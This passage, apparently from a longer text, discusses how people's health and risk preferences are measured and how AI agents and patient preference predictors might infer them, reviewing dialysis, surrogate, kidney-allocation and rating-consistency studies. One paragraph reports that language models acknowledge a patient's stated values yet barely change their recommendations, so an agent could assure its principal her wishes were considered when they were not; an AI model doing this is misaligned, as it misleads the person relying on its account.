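This gives $w(0.9)=0.71$. If the man follows this curve, he values life with arthritis at 0.71, and the standard gamble makes the illness look much milder than he considers it. Someone who really valued life with arthritis at 0.9 would accept only about a 1.2 per cent risk of death, and the standard gamble would give a value of 0.99.

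Loss aversion biases the figure in the same direction. If the man takes his present life as the reference point, the cure is a gain of $1-u$ and death is a loss of $u$. If he counts losses double, he is undecided when $0.9(1-u)=2\times 0.1\times u$, which makes $u$ about 0.82. Standard gambles tend to produce higher values than other methods, as we would expect from both calculations.

The woman on the plane faces a standard gamble in which the bad outcome is a numb leg rather than death. If she refuses an 80 per cent chance of relief, an agent that assumes expected utility will conclude that she rates her present life above 80 out of 100. But on Tversky and Kahneman's curve $w(0.8)$ is 0.61, so she would refuse whenever she rated it above 61. If her doctor later offered a drug certain to bring partial relief, which she would rate at 75, the agent would turn it down, though she might well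 want it. Her caution about the operation may deserve respect as an attitude to risk, but it shouldn't affect a choice between two certain outcomes. The agent can't correct for this simply by applying the curve in reverse, because the curve describes a typical person choosing between sums of money.

An alternative called the time trade-off avoids probabilities. Respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness, and an answer of eight gives the illness a value of 0.8. But people who care little about the distant future will readily give up their last years, which makes the illness look worse than they think it is.

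### Why patients and healthy people disagree

In 1978, Sackett and Torrance used the time trade-off to compare how the public and dialysis patients valued life on dialysis. The public valued a year on dialysis at 0.39 of a healthy year, while patients valued it at 0.56. This means that the public would give up about six years in ten to avoid dialysis, and patients would give up fewer than four and a half. Researchers have found gaps in the same direction for many other conditions.

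One explanation is that healthy people do not foresee how far they would adapt. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis et al., 2005) compared dialysis patients with healthy people, using handheld computers that asked about their mood at intervals over a week. It found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who predicted their mood on dialysis expected to be much unhappier than the patients were. If this is the whole explanation, healthy people's answers rest on a factual mistake about how they would feel, and the patients' answers are the better guide to an informed preference.

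Adaptation has limits, however. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), Oswald and Powdthavee used British survey data that followed people from before they became disabled. People with a moderate disability regained roughly half of the life satisfaction they had lost, and people with a severe one regained about 30 per cent. An agent that told a patient she would get used to anything would also be making a forecasting error.

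Healthy people may also think too narrowly about an illness. When asked about paraplegia, they may picture the wheelchair and forget that a person in one still has friends, work and television. If so, a better question would fix the problem, without any need to defer to patients. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) tested this in *Disability and Sunshine* by having people think about the many parts of life that a disability would not affect. This didn't raise their estimates of quality of life with paraplegia. Asking people to recall how their feelings about earlier upsets had changed over time did raise the estimates, which suggests that the problem is a failure to foresee adaptation rather than narrow focus. But participants could also guess from this exercise what answer the researchers expected, which may explain some of the increase.

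Errors of this kind extend beyond illness. *Is Money Overrated?* (Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião, 2026) proposes a model in which people overestimate how much satisfaction extra income will bring and so give income too much weight when they choose what to do with their lives.

Part of the gap could come from how people use a rating scale. A patient who rates her health at 80 out of 100 may mean 80 for someone with her condition. Ubel, Jankovic and colleagues (2005), in *What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?*, found that older people rated their own health lower when 100 stood for the perfect health of a 20-year-old. Where this happens, patients and healthy people may not disagree, so there is no reason to prefer either group's answer until both have used the same scale. But this does not explain Sackett and Torrance's result well, because a year of life means the same to both groups.

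Illness may also change what people care about. A keen runner who loses the use of her legs may come to care more about music, and by her new values she has lost less than she had feared. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith and colleagues, 2006) hints at such a change. In a colostomy, a surgeon redirects the bowel through the wall of the abdomen into a bag. People living with a colostomy would give up less of their remaining life to be rid of it than former patients, whose operation had been reversed. The former patients answered much like members of the public, though they had lived with the bag and so cannot have been ignorant of it. They may have forgotten how well they coped, or their values may have changed back after the reversal. If values changed, neither group has made a mistake, and choosing between their answers is a moral question that more data cannot settle.

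Patients can be in a good mood without being content with their illness. Riis and colleagues' dialysis patients were about as cheerful as healthy people, yet Sackett and Torrance's would have given up more than four of every ten years of life to spend the rest in full health. The studies involved different patients and were nearly three decades apart, but their results suggest that people want health for reasons besides how they feel from hour to hour.

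The woman with back pain is both a patient living with the pain and a healthy person imagining the numb leg. She has probably adapted to the pain more than an outsider would guess, and she probably overestimates how miserable a numb leg would make her. She barely remembers life without pain, so she may also have forgotten what she is missing. All of this would make her more reluctant to have the operation. An agent could tell her how people with numb legs describe their days and then ask her again. It would have much less justification for deciding on its own that she will adapt and accepting the slot for her.

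### Instructions written before the illness

An advance directive is a document stating what treatment someone wants if she becomes unable to decide. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a scoping review, most people never write one, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. A directive also records an answer to a hypothetical question, which a doctor may read years later.

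Whether a directive still holds depends partly on how stable the patient's wishes are. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable and about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. That 30 per cent is a rough summary of the review's finding that more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Seriously ill people's preferences were more stable than those of healthy older adults, and wishes to refuse a treatment were more stable than wishes to have it. A reader of directives can therefore put more trust in a refusal from someone who had already experienced the illness than in a healthy person's request for every possible treatment.

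Some changes in preference also reverse. Ditto and colleagues (2006), in *Context Changes Choices*, interviewed older adults before a stay in hospital, soon after it, and again some months later. The patients wanted less life-sustaining treatment just after leaving hospital, then returned to nearly their earlier views. If another emergency had come that month, doctors following the usual advice to use the most recent instruction would have acted on the temporary view. It is hard to say which view was better informed, because the patients had just experienced hospital treatment but were also tired and weak.

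A stable instruction can still rest on a mistake. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) asked older Swiss adults how likely a 70-year-old was to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside hospital. Only 9.3 per cent answered correctly. Of those surveyed, 65.2 per cent wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped, and people who overestimated survival were more likely to want it. The survey can't show that correct figures would have changed anyone's mind, since people who badly want to live may also be more hopeful about the odds. But if people record a decision about resuscitation on a form that doesn't give the odds, many of their preferences are likely to be uninformed.

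### What relatives know

If a patient has left no usable instruction, doctors in many countries ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a question about what the patient would decide if she were able to, and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Relatives are often poor at predicting what the patient would decide.

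*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

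An experiment supports that last finding. In *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), Ditto and colleagues randomly assigned 401 older patients and their surrogates to use one of two kinds of directive, with or without a discussion, or to use none. No version made the surrogates' predictions of the patients' wishes more accurate. One reason may be that people rely on their own wishes when they guess someone else's. Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'.

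*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* concludes that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. This understates their accuracy if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time. A tougher comparison is with always guessing the most popular choice. If 65 per cent of people want resuscitation, that guess is right 65 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the patient, and a husband who is right 68 per cent of the time does only slightly better despite decades of marriage.

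These studies also score relatives against answers that patients gave while well enough for an interview, so a wife who correctly senses that her husband would feel differently once he was dying is marked wrong.

### Predicting the choice by machine

If relatives do little better than guessing the most popular choice, a statistical model might predict a patient's wishes more accurately. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this idea to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested asking large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and what they would want in various medical scenarios. A patient preference predictor would then estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from the answers of similar people.

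The first machine-learning version came more than ten years later. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European ageing survey to predict whether a person would want resuscitation. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, a second on information that a hospital record would probably contain, and a third on richer details of the person's preferences. They tested each model on people who were not in its training data. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

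How impressive this result is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If the share was near the 65 per cent that Meier and colleagues found among older Swiss adults, predicting "yes" for everyone would have come within about six percentage points of the best model's accuracy. And if these participants overestimated survival as widely as Meier's did, the model predicts what people want when they are mistaken about the odds, and a more accurate version would reflect that mistake more closely.

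*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed the P4, a language model trained further on an individual's own data, such as emails and past treatment decisions, so that its predictions would reflect that person and not just people of the same age and background. The closest tests have used simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given some of the choices of 50 synthetic cancer patients, generated from real survey answers, and predicted their other choices between treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and giving it more than ten sample choices did not improve its accuracy. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, used 605 synthetic kidney patients with more varied preferences. GPT-4's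 accuracy was 75.5 per cent when it was given one earlier choice by the patient and 78.2 per cent when it was given three.

A synthetic patient is probably easier to predict than a frightened hospital patient, because she follows whatever rule the researchers used to generate her. Results with real people are less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models 20 of a person's judgements about who should receive a transplant did not, on the whole, improve their predictions of that person's other judgements. Small neural networks trained on the same 20 examples reached 82 per cent accuracy when people had to pick a recipient and 76 per cent when they could decline to choose. The examples therefore contained information about the person's views that the language models failed to extract from the prompt.

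Kenny Choo and co-authors (2025) had 15 people in workshops train a prototype, ACPAgent, to speak for them in planning future care, and report 86.7 per cent agreement with it. The group was small, and its members judged the agent while they were well, so their approval is weak evidence of what they would want during an illness.

A model may also be told what a patient wants and make little use of it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 medical cases with and without a sentence from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. The models always acknowledged the patient's values, but their recommendations shifted only modestly. An agent could therefore assure its principal that it had taken her wishes into account, yet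 recommend much the same treatment as it would have without them.

### Objections to the predictors

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails no matter what writing the patient has left behind. If her emails contain a clear statement about life support, doctors and relatives can read it themselves, with more context than a generated answer would keep. If her emails contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce a plausible answer, which will at best reflect what people like her tend to want.

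This argument is strong for the two extremes, but most people fall between them. A patient who never mentioned ventilators may still have written a great deal about her mother's last years, and connecting the two takes judgement. Doctors may also lack the time to read 20,000 emails. A model could help by finding the relevant passages and showing them to the family, which would avoid most of Marchegiani's objection. The agent in the surgery case should do the same with its principal's one conversation about surgery. It can reread her words instead of generating what she might have said.

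Models trained on medical records may treat some groups of patients unfairly. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that these records often under-document what marginalised patients want. It also reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on these records could mistake distrust of hospitals for a wish to have every treatment. The paper suggests that models built on a particular patient's own data would do much better, but a patient who distrusts hospitals may have left little such data.

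*Patient preference predictors revisited* objects that the models ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. The outlook for a patient with a severe brain injury may be unclear on the first day and much clearer two weeks later. Her family might accept intensive treatment for those two weeks but refuse to continue it indefinitely. A predictor trained to output yes or no for a treatment cannot represent a choice to try it for a limited time.

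Other critics argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding her reasons and applying them, so even an accurate prediction fails to respect it if made without that understanding. The objection has some force against a machine that decides alone, but less against one that advises a relative, who can ask whether the prediction fits the person she knew. It would also apply to many relatives if Fagerlin and colleagues are right that they tend to project their own wishes onto the patient.

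*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) is a reply by the proposers of personalised predictors to their published critics. It accepts that some of the concerns are serious but argues that none is a reason not to develop the technology, and it calls for careful design, regulation and more philosophical work. It also stresses that in many of these cases no treatment is clearly best on medical grounds, so the decision depends on the patient's values, and relatives find it very stressful to be solely responsible for guessing them. That is a good reason to build and test predictors, but the results so far don't justify letting one overrule a family.

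### Choosing between whole lives

The standard gamble requires people to judge a probability of death, which most have never had to do. In *Living Large or Long*, Chandra, Schwartzstein and colleagues (2025) remove the probability by asking survey respondents to compare two complete lives. Economists usually estimate what people would pay for longer life from the extra wages workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. When the researchers registered their design, they listed as one advantage that respondents don't have to evaluate a very small probability correctly.

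In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave the same choices to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The human answers come from the survey registered in 2025, which ran in March and April of that year. The team reported the survey results separately in 2026. They collected the model's answers before those results were public, so GPT-5.4 cannot have learned the results from its training data.

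Each story described a fictional person's life in three to five paragraphs, ending with the age and cause of death. One example, published as an illustration but not used in the survey, follows a folk musician who toured with her brothers, collected cowboy boots, never married and died of meningitis. The researchers wrote 28 stories and randomly varied details, including the age at death (60 to 90), the household income (up to a third above or below a typical figure for the job), and whether a sentence mentioned hardship at work. People read two stories and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" After excluding people who rushed or failed checks for AI use, the researchers had 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They weighted this sample to resemble American adults.

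Because income and age at death varied independently, the researchers could work out how much income people would give up for a longer life. But the question included no probabilities, so the answers don't show how much risk anyone would take to get the life they prefer. Readers also still had to imagine lives they hadn't led. A full story may keep them from focusing too narrowly on the illness, since it also includes friends and hobbies, but nothing in the method ensures that they foresee how they would adapt.

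People were fairly noisy. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a person answers at random with probability $\nu$ and otherwise follows a fixed preference. Two answers then agree systematically only when neither is random, so the correlation between them is

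$$C=(1-\nu)^2$$

and $\nu=1-\sqrt{0.49}$, or about 30 per cent. This also casts some doubt on what the studies of advance instructions measured. If a quarter of people switch between two fictional lives within a month, much of the 30 per cent change in end-of-life wishes may be noise and not a change of mind, although people probably think harder about their own deaths than about a fictional character's.

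Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 68 per cent when it reasoned first. It matched people's choices more often than other people did because it answers more consistently than they do and tends to choose what the majority prefers. After allowing for noise, the researchers estimated that people split 80 to 20 on the average pair, and that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered at once and in 92 per cent when it reasoned.

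The model also came close to some of people's trade-offs. Without reasoning, its valuations of the 28 stories, measured in income, rose one for one with people's and accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in them. Relative to income, it valued extra years of life 44 per cent more than people did and put 32 per cent less weight on hardship at work, but the human estimates are uncertain enough that both differences could be due to chance. With reasoning, it valued extra years at more than twice the human figure, a difference that chance does not explain. Reasoning therefore made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing trade-offs, so a model that predicts choices well may not reproduce trade-offs well.

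The order of the two stories also affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Abdel Haq and colleagues corrected for this bias statistically across thousands of pairs. An agent that asks a model about a single decision should at least ask twice, with the options reversed the second time.

An agent acting for one person needs to know how she differs from the majority, and GPT-5.4 made no progress on this. The researchers told it each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then added answers to eight questions about attitudes, including willingness to take risks. The extra information changed many of the model's choices, but agreement with the person went from 66 to 68 per cent without reasoning and from 68 to 67 per cent with it. The researchers estimate that perfect knowledge of what most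 people prefer would match a person's answer about 69 per cent of the time, and perfect knowledge of that person's own preference about 85 per cent. GPT-5.4 was already close to the first figure, so most of what it still lacked was knowledge of the individual, which the short questionnaire did not supply.

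## Asking the same question again: kidney allocation and ratings of AI answers

When Abdel Haq and colleagues showed people the same two lives four weeks apart, about a quarter of the choices changed, and the researchers treated those changes as random error. But some people may have reconsidered and reached a better view. An agent should ignore a slip and follow a change of mind, so it needs to tell them apart. Two groups of researchers have studied this problem. One repeatedly asked people who should get a kidney, and the other looked for contradictions in people's ratings of AI answers and prompts. Neither task involves a risk to the person answering, but most people have as little practice at allocating kidneys as the woman on the plane has at choosing surgery.

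### Sixty pairs of patients, up to five times

For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for five online sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

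Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them. Someone who finished all five sessions therefore answered each of these pairs ten times. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. In one of the hardest pairs, patient A had waited longer, could work more hours, had a healthier weight and had committed no violent crimes. Patient B had four dependents to A's two, would gain 15 years instead of 10, did not drink, and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

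The researchers defined the response stability of person $i$ on pair $S$ as

$$RS(S;i)=\frac{\text{times } i \text{ chose their more common answer to } S}{\text{times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20 per cent. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Their answers were most stable on the two easy pairs and significantly less stable on the other four.

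These figures can't be compared directly with the quarter of choices that changed between the fictional lives, because the two measures differ. If someone picks A with a probability of 80 per cent each time, any two of her answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. An instability of 6 to 20 per cent therefore allows two answers to disagree up to about 11 to 32 per cent of the time, and Abdel Haq and colleagues' result falls in that range. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would have an average stability of 0.66 rather than 0.5, because six tosses usually give more of one side than the other. Answering at random therefore gives an instability of about 34 per cent, and an instability of 20 per cent is more than halfway there.

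The true figure may be even higher, because only a third of the people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and they were probably more patient than those who left. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study with fewer than 50 participants, also questioned whether researchers can assume that moral answers are stable.

### Changes in how people decide

A person can also change how she weighs the features, which Keswani and colleagues measured as model stability. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from one session, then did the same for the next session. They counted how often the two models made the same prediction on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for matches expected by chance. Suppose a woman's Monday and Thursday models agree on 80 per cent of pairs, and chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. Her model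 stability is 0.6, because agreement is 30 points above chance out of a possible 50.

Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ somewhat even if the person never changes, which probably helps explain why people with unstable answers also tended to have unstable models. But constant noise would not make agreement fall as the gap grew, so some people probably did change how they chose.

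Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are not just random noise either, because people changed their answers more often on difficult pairs, measured by how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own fitted weights. This argument is weaker than it looks, because under the Bradley–Terry model randomness overturns a small lead more often than a large one. Close pairs would therefore produce more changed answers even if every change were a slip.

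The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures. The 196 people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. Another 55 people had unstable answers but fairly stable models. They kept weighing many features in much the same way, which may have made many of their choices close. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures. They used the most features, changed the weights considerably from session to session, and answered faster than the group of 55. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people in this last group either treated each case separately or answered more randomly.

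These changes are hard to interpret for a particular person because different causes can produce the same choices. Suppose a woman starts by weighing all eight features and, after 200 cases, is choosing whoever has more children. She may have discovered that children matter most to her, and an agent should then follow her later answers. Or she may be tired and using a shortcut, in which case her earlier answers are the better guide.

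The order and timing of a person's answers could help narrow down why the answers changed. Someone who chooses A six times and then B four times has a stability of 0.6, and so does someone who switches back and forth but ends with the same totals. The first looks much more like someone who has changed her mind. The formula also treats a reversal within one session, which took about 22 minutes, like a reversal a week later, although people are less likely to reconsider their values in 22 minutes. Even if these cases were separated, a lasting switch could still mean that the person had adopted a shortcut, not that her values had changed.

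Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, though their own data suggest some caution. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers gave the ratings that least matched their choices, apparently because they reported using more features than they did. The difference was borderline significant and did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, an agent that asks the woman why she changed her answer should treat her explanation as further evidence, since she may not know the reason.

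Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model was less accurate for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a model that always predicts someone's usual answer will be wrong whenever that person answers differently. For the most unstable group, the networks trained on the first, third and fourth sessions also got worse the further ahead they predicted. The fitted increase in error was only a few percentage points, but the study lasted little more than a week, and people may change more over months or years.

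### Answers without a preference behind them

Both explanations so far assume that the person has a preference, which either changed or was expressed incorrectly. Ghafouri and colleagues think people who rate AI outputs may often have no preference to express. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked about the same political issue months apart often gave almost random answers.

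They sort ratings into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. Non-attitudes come from people with no view, and they would exclude these from the training data or give them little weight. For constructed preferences, they recommend better questions and cautious interpretation. Measurement artefacts come from failures of the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale or not reading the response. Genuine preferences may still be only loosely formed.

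Three tests help to distinguish these. If someone answers differently when the same question returns later, she may have no attitude. If she answers differently when only the wording changes, she is probably constructing her preference from the wording. If swapping the order of two options changes her choice, she may be taking the first acceptable one to save effort. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data and only described the third. For ratings out of 100, they usually counted answers up to 15 points apart as consistent.

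Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people's ratings stayed consistent over time, using data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical replies from the same model to the same message differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

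The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so we can't infer from the proportions how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also based the classification partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so they unsurprisingly classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude. Some of the 44 may not be true repeats. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model together, so identical replies could have appeared at the same time. Others may have followed different conversations, and "You're welcome!" reads differently after good advice than after bad.

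### How the 18.6 per cent was measured

In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

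Li and colleagues may have introduced some of these differences deliberately when they built the dataset. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two, so similar prompts may be milder and stronger versions of one request. In one of the "equivalent" pairs, only the first prompt adds that the person wants to find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them". In a different pair, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a statement of harmless intent as a good reason for a lower rating.

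Their most striking claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers needed another measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and computed

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}_{a}^{\text{rand}}(t)]}$$

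The numerator is the variance of rater $a$'s scores for the prompts in theme $t$. The denominator is the average variance of random sets of the same size drawn from all of that rater's scores. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near or above 1 as a sign of weak, absent or unstable ones.

Suppose two people rate five prompts about children, ranging from an innocent question to an obviously dangerous request. One gives scores of 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80, a variance of 14. The other gives 10, 30, 60, 80 and 95, a variance of 980. If random sets of five prompts have an average variance of 700 for both raters, dividing by that average gives ratios of 0.02 and 1.4. The second rater counts as very inconsistent, although she has distinguished the innocent question from the dangerous request and might give the same scores next week. The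 ratio therefore measures whether people judge prompts by their subject more than whether their answers are stable.

This could also explain why the supposedly consistent raters were stricter, scoring prompts 13 points higher on average than the other raters did. Someone who treats every prompt on a dangerous subject as dangerous will give mild prompts high scores too.

The percentage is also doubtful. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated votes by panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The total is 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, so the published figure seems to be the sum of the two results. Removing the less consistent half of raters would account for only the 17 reversals, or 11.3 per cent. The 13-point gap is between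 the two halves, so it also overstates the effect of the filter, which would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Some reversals would probably occur whichever half the researchers removed. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. When 55 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will vote the other way about 41 per cent of the time. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 reversals were related to consistency.

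So the result supports the conclusion that verdicts on borderline prompts depend on who rates them, but it doesn't show that the excluded ratings were not preferences. Li and colleagues treat such disagreement as information. They found, for instance, that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and that safety models predicted individuals' ratings better when adapted to those individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The kidney study gives better evidence for their general warning about unstable answers, because its participants actually answered the same questions more than once.

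### Choosing A three times out of four

All of this is compatible with what economists call a random utility model, which treats choices as a fixed preference plus some random variation. In this model, a person who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a learner can record as a Bradley–Terry lead of about 1.1 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, where different legitimate considerations come to mind on different occasions. But they object that the same 75 per cent can also come from someone with no preference, or from features of the question that a model should not learn.

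Asking more questions will usually reveal that a person has no preference. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a 31 per cent chance of picking A at least three times out of four, but only a 2 per cent chance of picking it at least 15 times out of 20. But if someone always picks the option on the left, and A happens to be there three-quarters of the time, they will pick A 75 per cent of the time, and more questions will only make that figure look more certain. Putting A on each side equally often prevents this.

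The effects of wording have no equally simple fix. If the woman accepts the operation when the agent asks about relief and refuses when it asks about her leg, her acceptance rate depends on how many questions of each type the agent asks. The agent should record each question's wording with her answer, so that it can see this pattern before combining the answers.

Even a reliable 75 per cent, like any Bradley–Terry score, doesn't show how much the person cares about the choice. It could come from a woman who barely minds which option she gets, or from one who is torn between two things she values highly. The agent could find out which by asking how much she would mind getting the option she didn't pick.

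### What a learner can do with unstable answers

Discarding unstable answers makes sense when a company has thousands of ratings, some of them about trivial exchanges such as greetings, but it works badly for an agent with one principal. Participants in the kidney study changed their answers most on hard trade-offs, so discarding those answers would leave mainly the easy cases. A reward function fitted to what remains would make the person look more certain than she is.

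A gentler method is to give each answer a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 during training and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on answer $i$. An answer with a weight of 0.2 counts a fifth as much as one with a weight of 1. This still tilts the result towards easy cases, though less severely. A learner can instead give recent answers more weight, which suits someone who is gradually working out what she wants. It would be a mistake with someone who is getting tired, or with the older patients whose wishes shifted only briefly after a stay in hospital.

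The agent can also keep the whole spread of answers. On the earlier scale, the operation was worth 80. Suppose the woman rates her present life at 70 in seven answers out of ten and at 88 in the other three. The average is 75.4, so an agent that used only the average would accept the slot. The spread would also show that she preferred to decline in three answers out of ten. That doesn't settle the decision, and choosing at random in those proportions would be a terrible way to decide on surgery. But the disagreement among her answers would give the agent one more reason to ask the hospital for time.

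Asking again is usually the best option if there is time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, and estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 rating task. But an agent can't hide a repeated question about spinal surgery among 59 others. The woman will remember her first answer and may repeat it to be consistent, or she may take the second question as a hint that she answered wrongly. Choosing the questions more cleverly won't necessarily help. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit depends on the model's assumptions and on how much the person's answers vary.

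If the woman has already given two different answers, the agent could show her both and ask what changed. She might say she had forgotten that her sister could look after her in the spring. Because that fact is relevant, her later answer should count for more. If she doesn't know why her answer changed, the agent has learned less about her wishes, but it knows not to act on the latest answer alone.

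Sometimes the learner should conclude that the person has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty, which at least keeps the task from creating preferences they didn't have. An agent still has to decide what to do with that answer. If the woman has no view on which of two equally safe anaesthetics she gets, the agent can leave the choice to the anaesthetist. It should be much slower to conclude that she has no preference about the operation itself, which involves pain, walking and fear. If she wavers about that, she is probably torn, and an agent that assumed she had no preference would make the decision for her.

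## Telling an AI agent how much risk to take

Before she boarded the plane, the woman could have written her agent a paragraph about the risks she is willing to take, but this helps only if she can describe her attitude to risk. She could instead have given it a record of her past decisions and let it draw its own conclusions, though those decisions would have to resemble the new one to be of any help.

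### A paragraph against thirteen choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches using lotteries. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each participant first chose between two lotteries 13 times, with the average payment, the variability and a few other figures on screen. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their own choices. Later they made 13 new choices themselves.

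For each person, the researchers set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They gave one agent only the first 13 choices and the other only the written instructions. Both agents then predicted the person's 13 new choices.

Everyone received $5 for finishing, plus a bonus from a single lottery. The lottery could come from the person's own new choices or from either agent's decisions, so vague instructions could cost people money. Participants didn't know that the researchers would also use their new choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions. The researchers excluded 23 people who had pasted in text and six whose instructions were useless, such as "select A". Excluding those six probably makes written instructions look slightly better than they are in practice.

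| What the prediction was based on | Correct predictions | Out of 13 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
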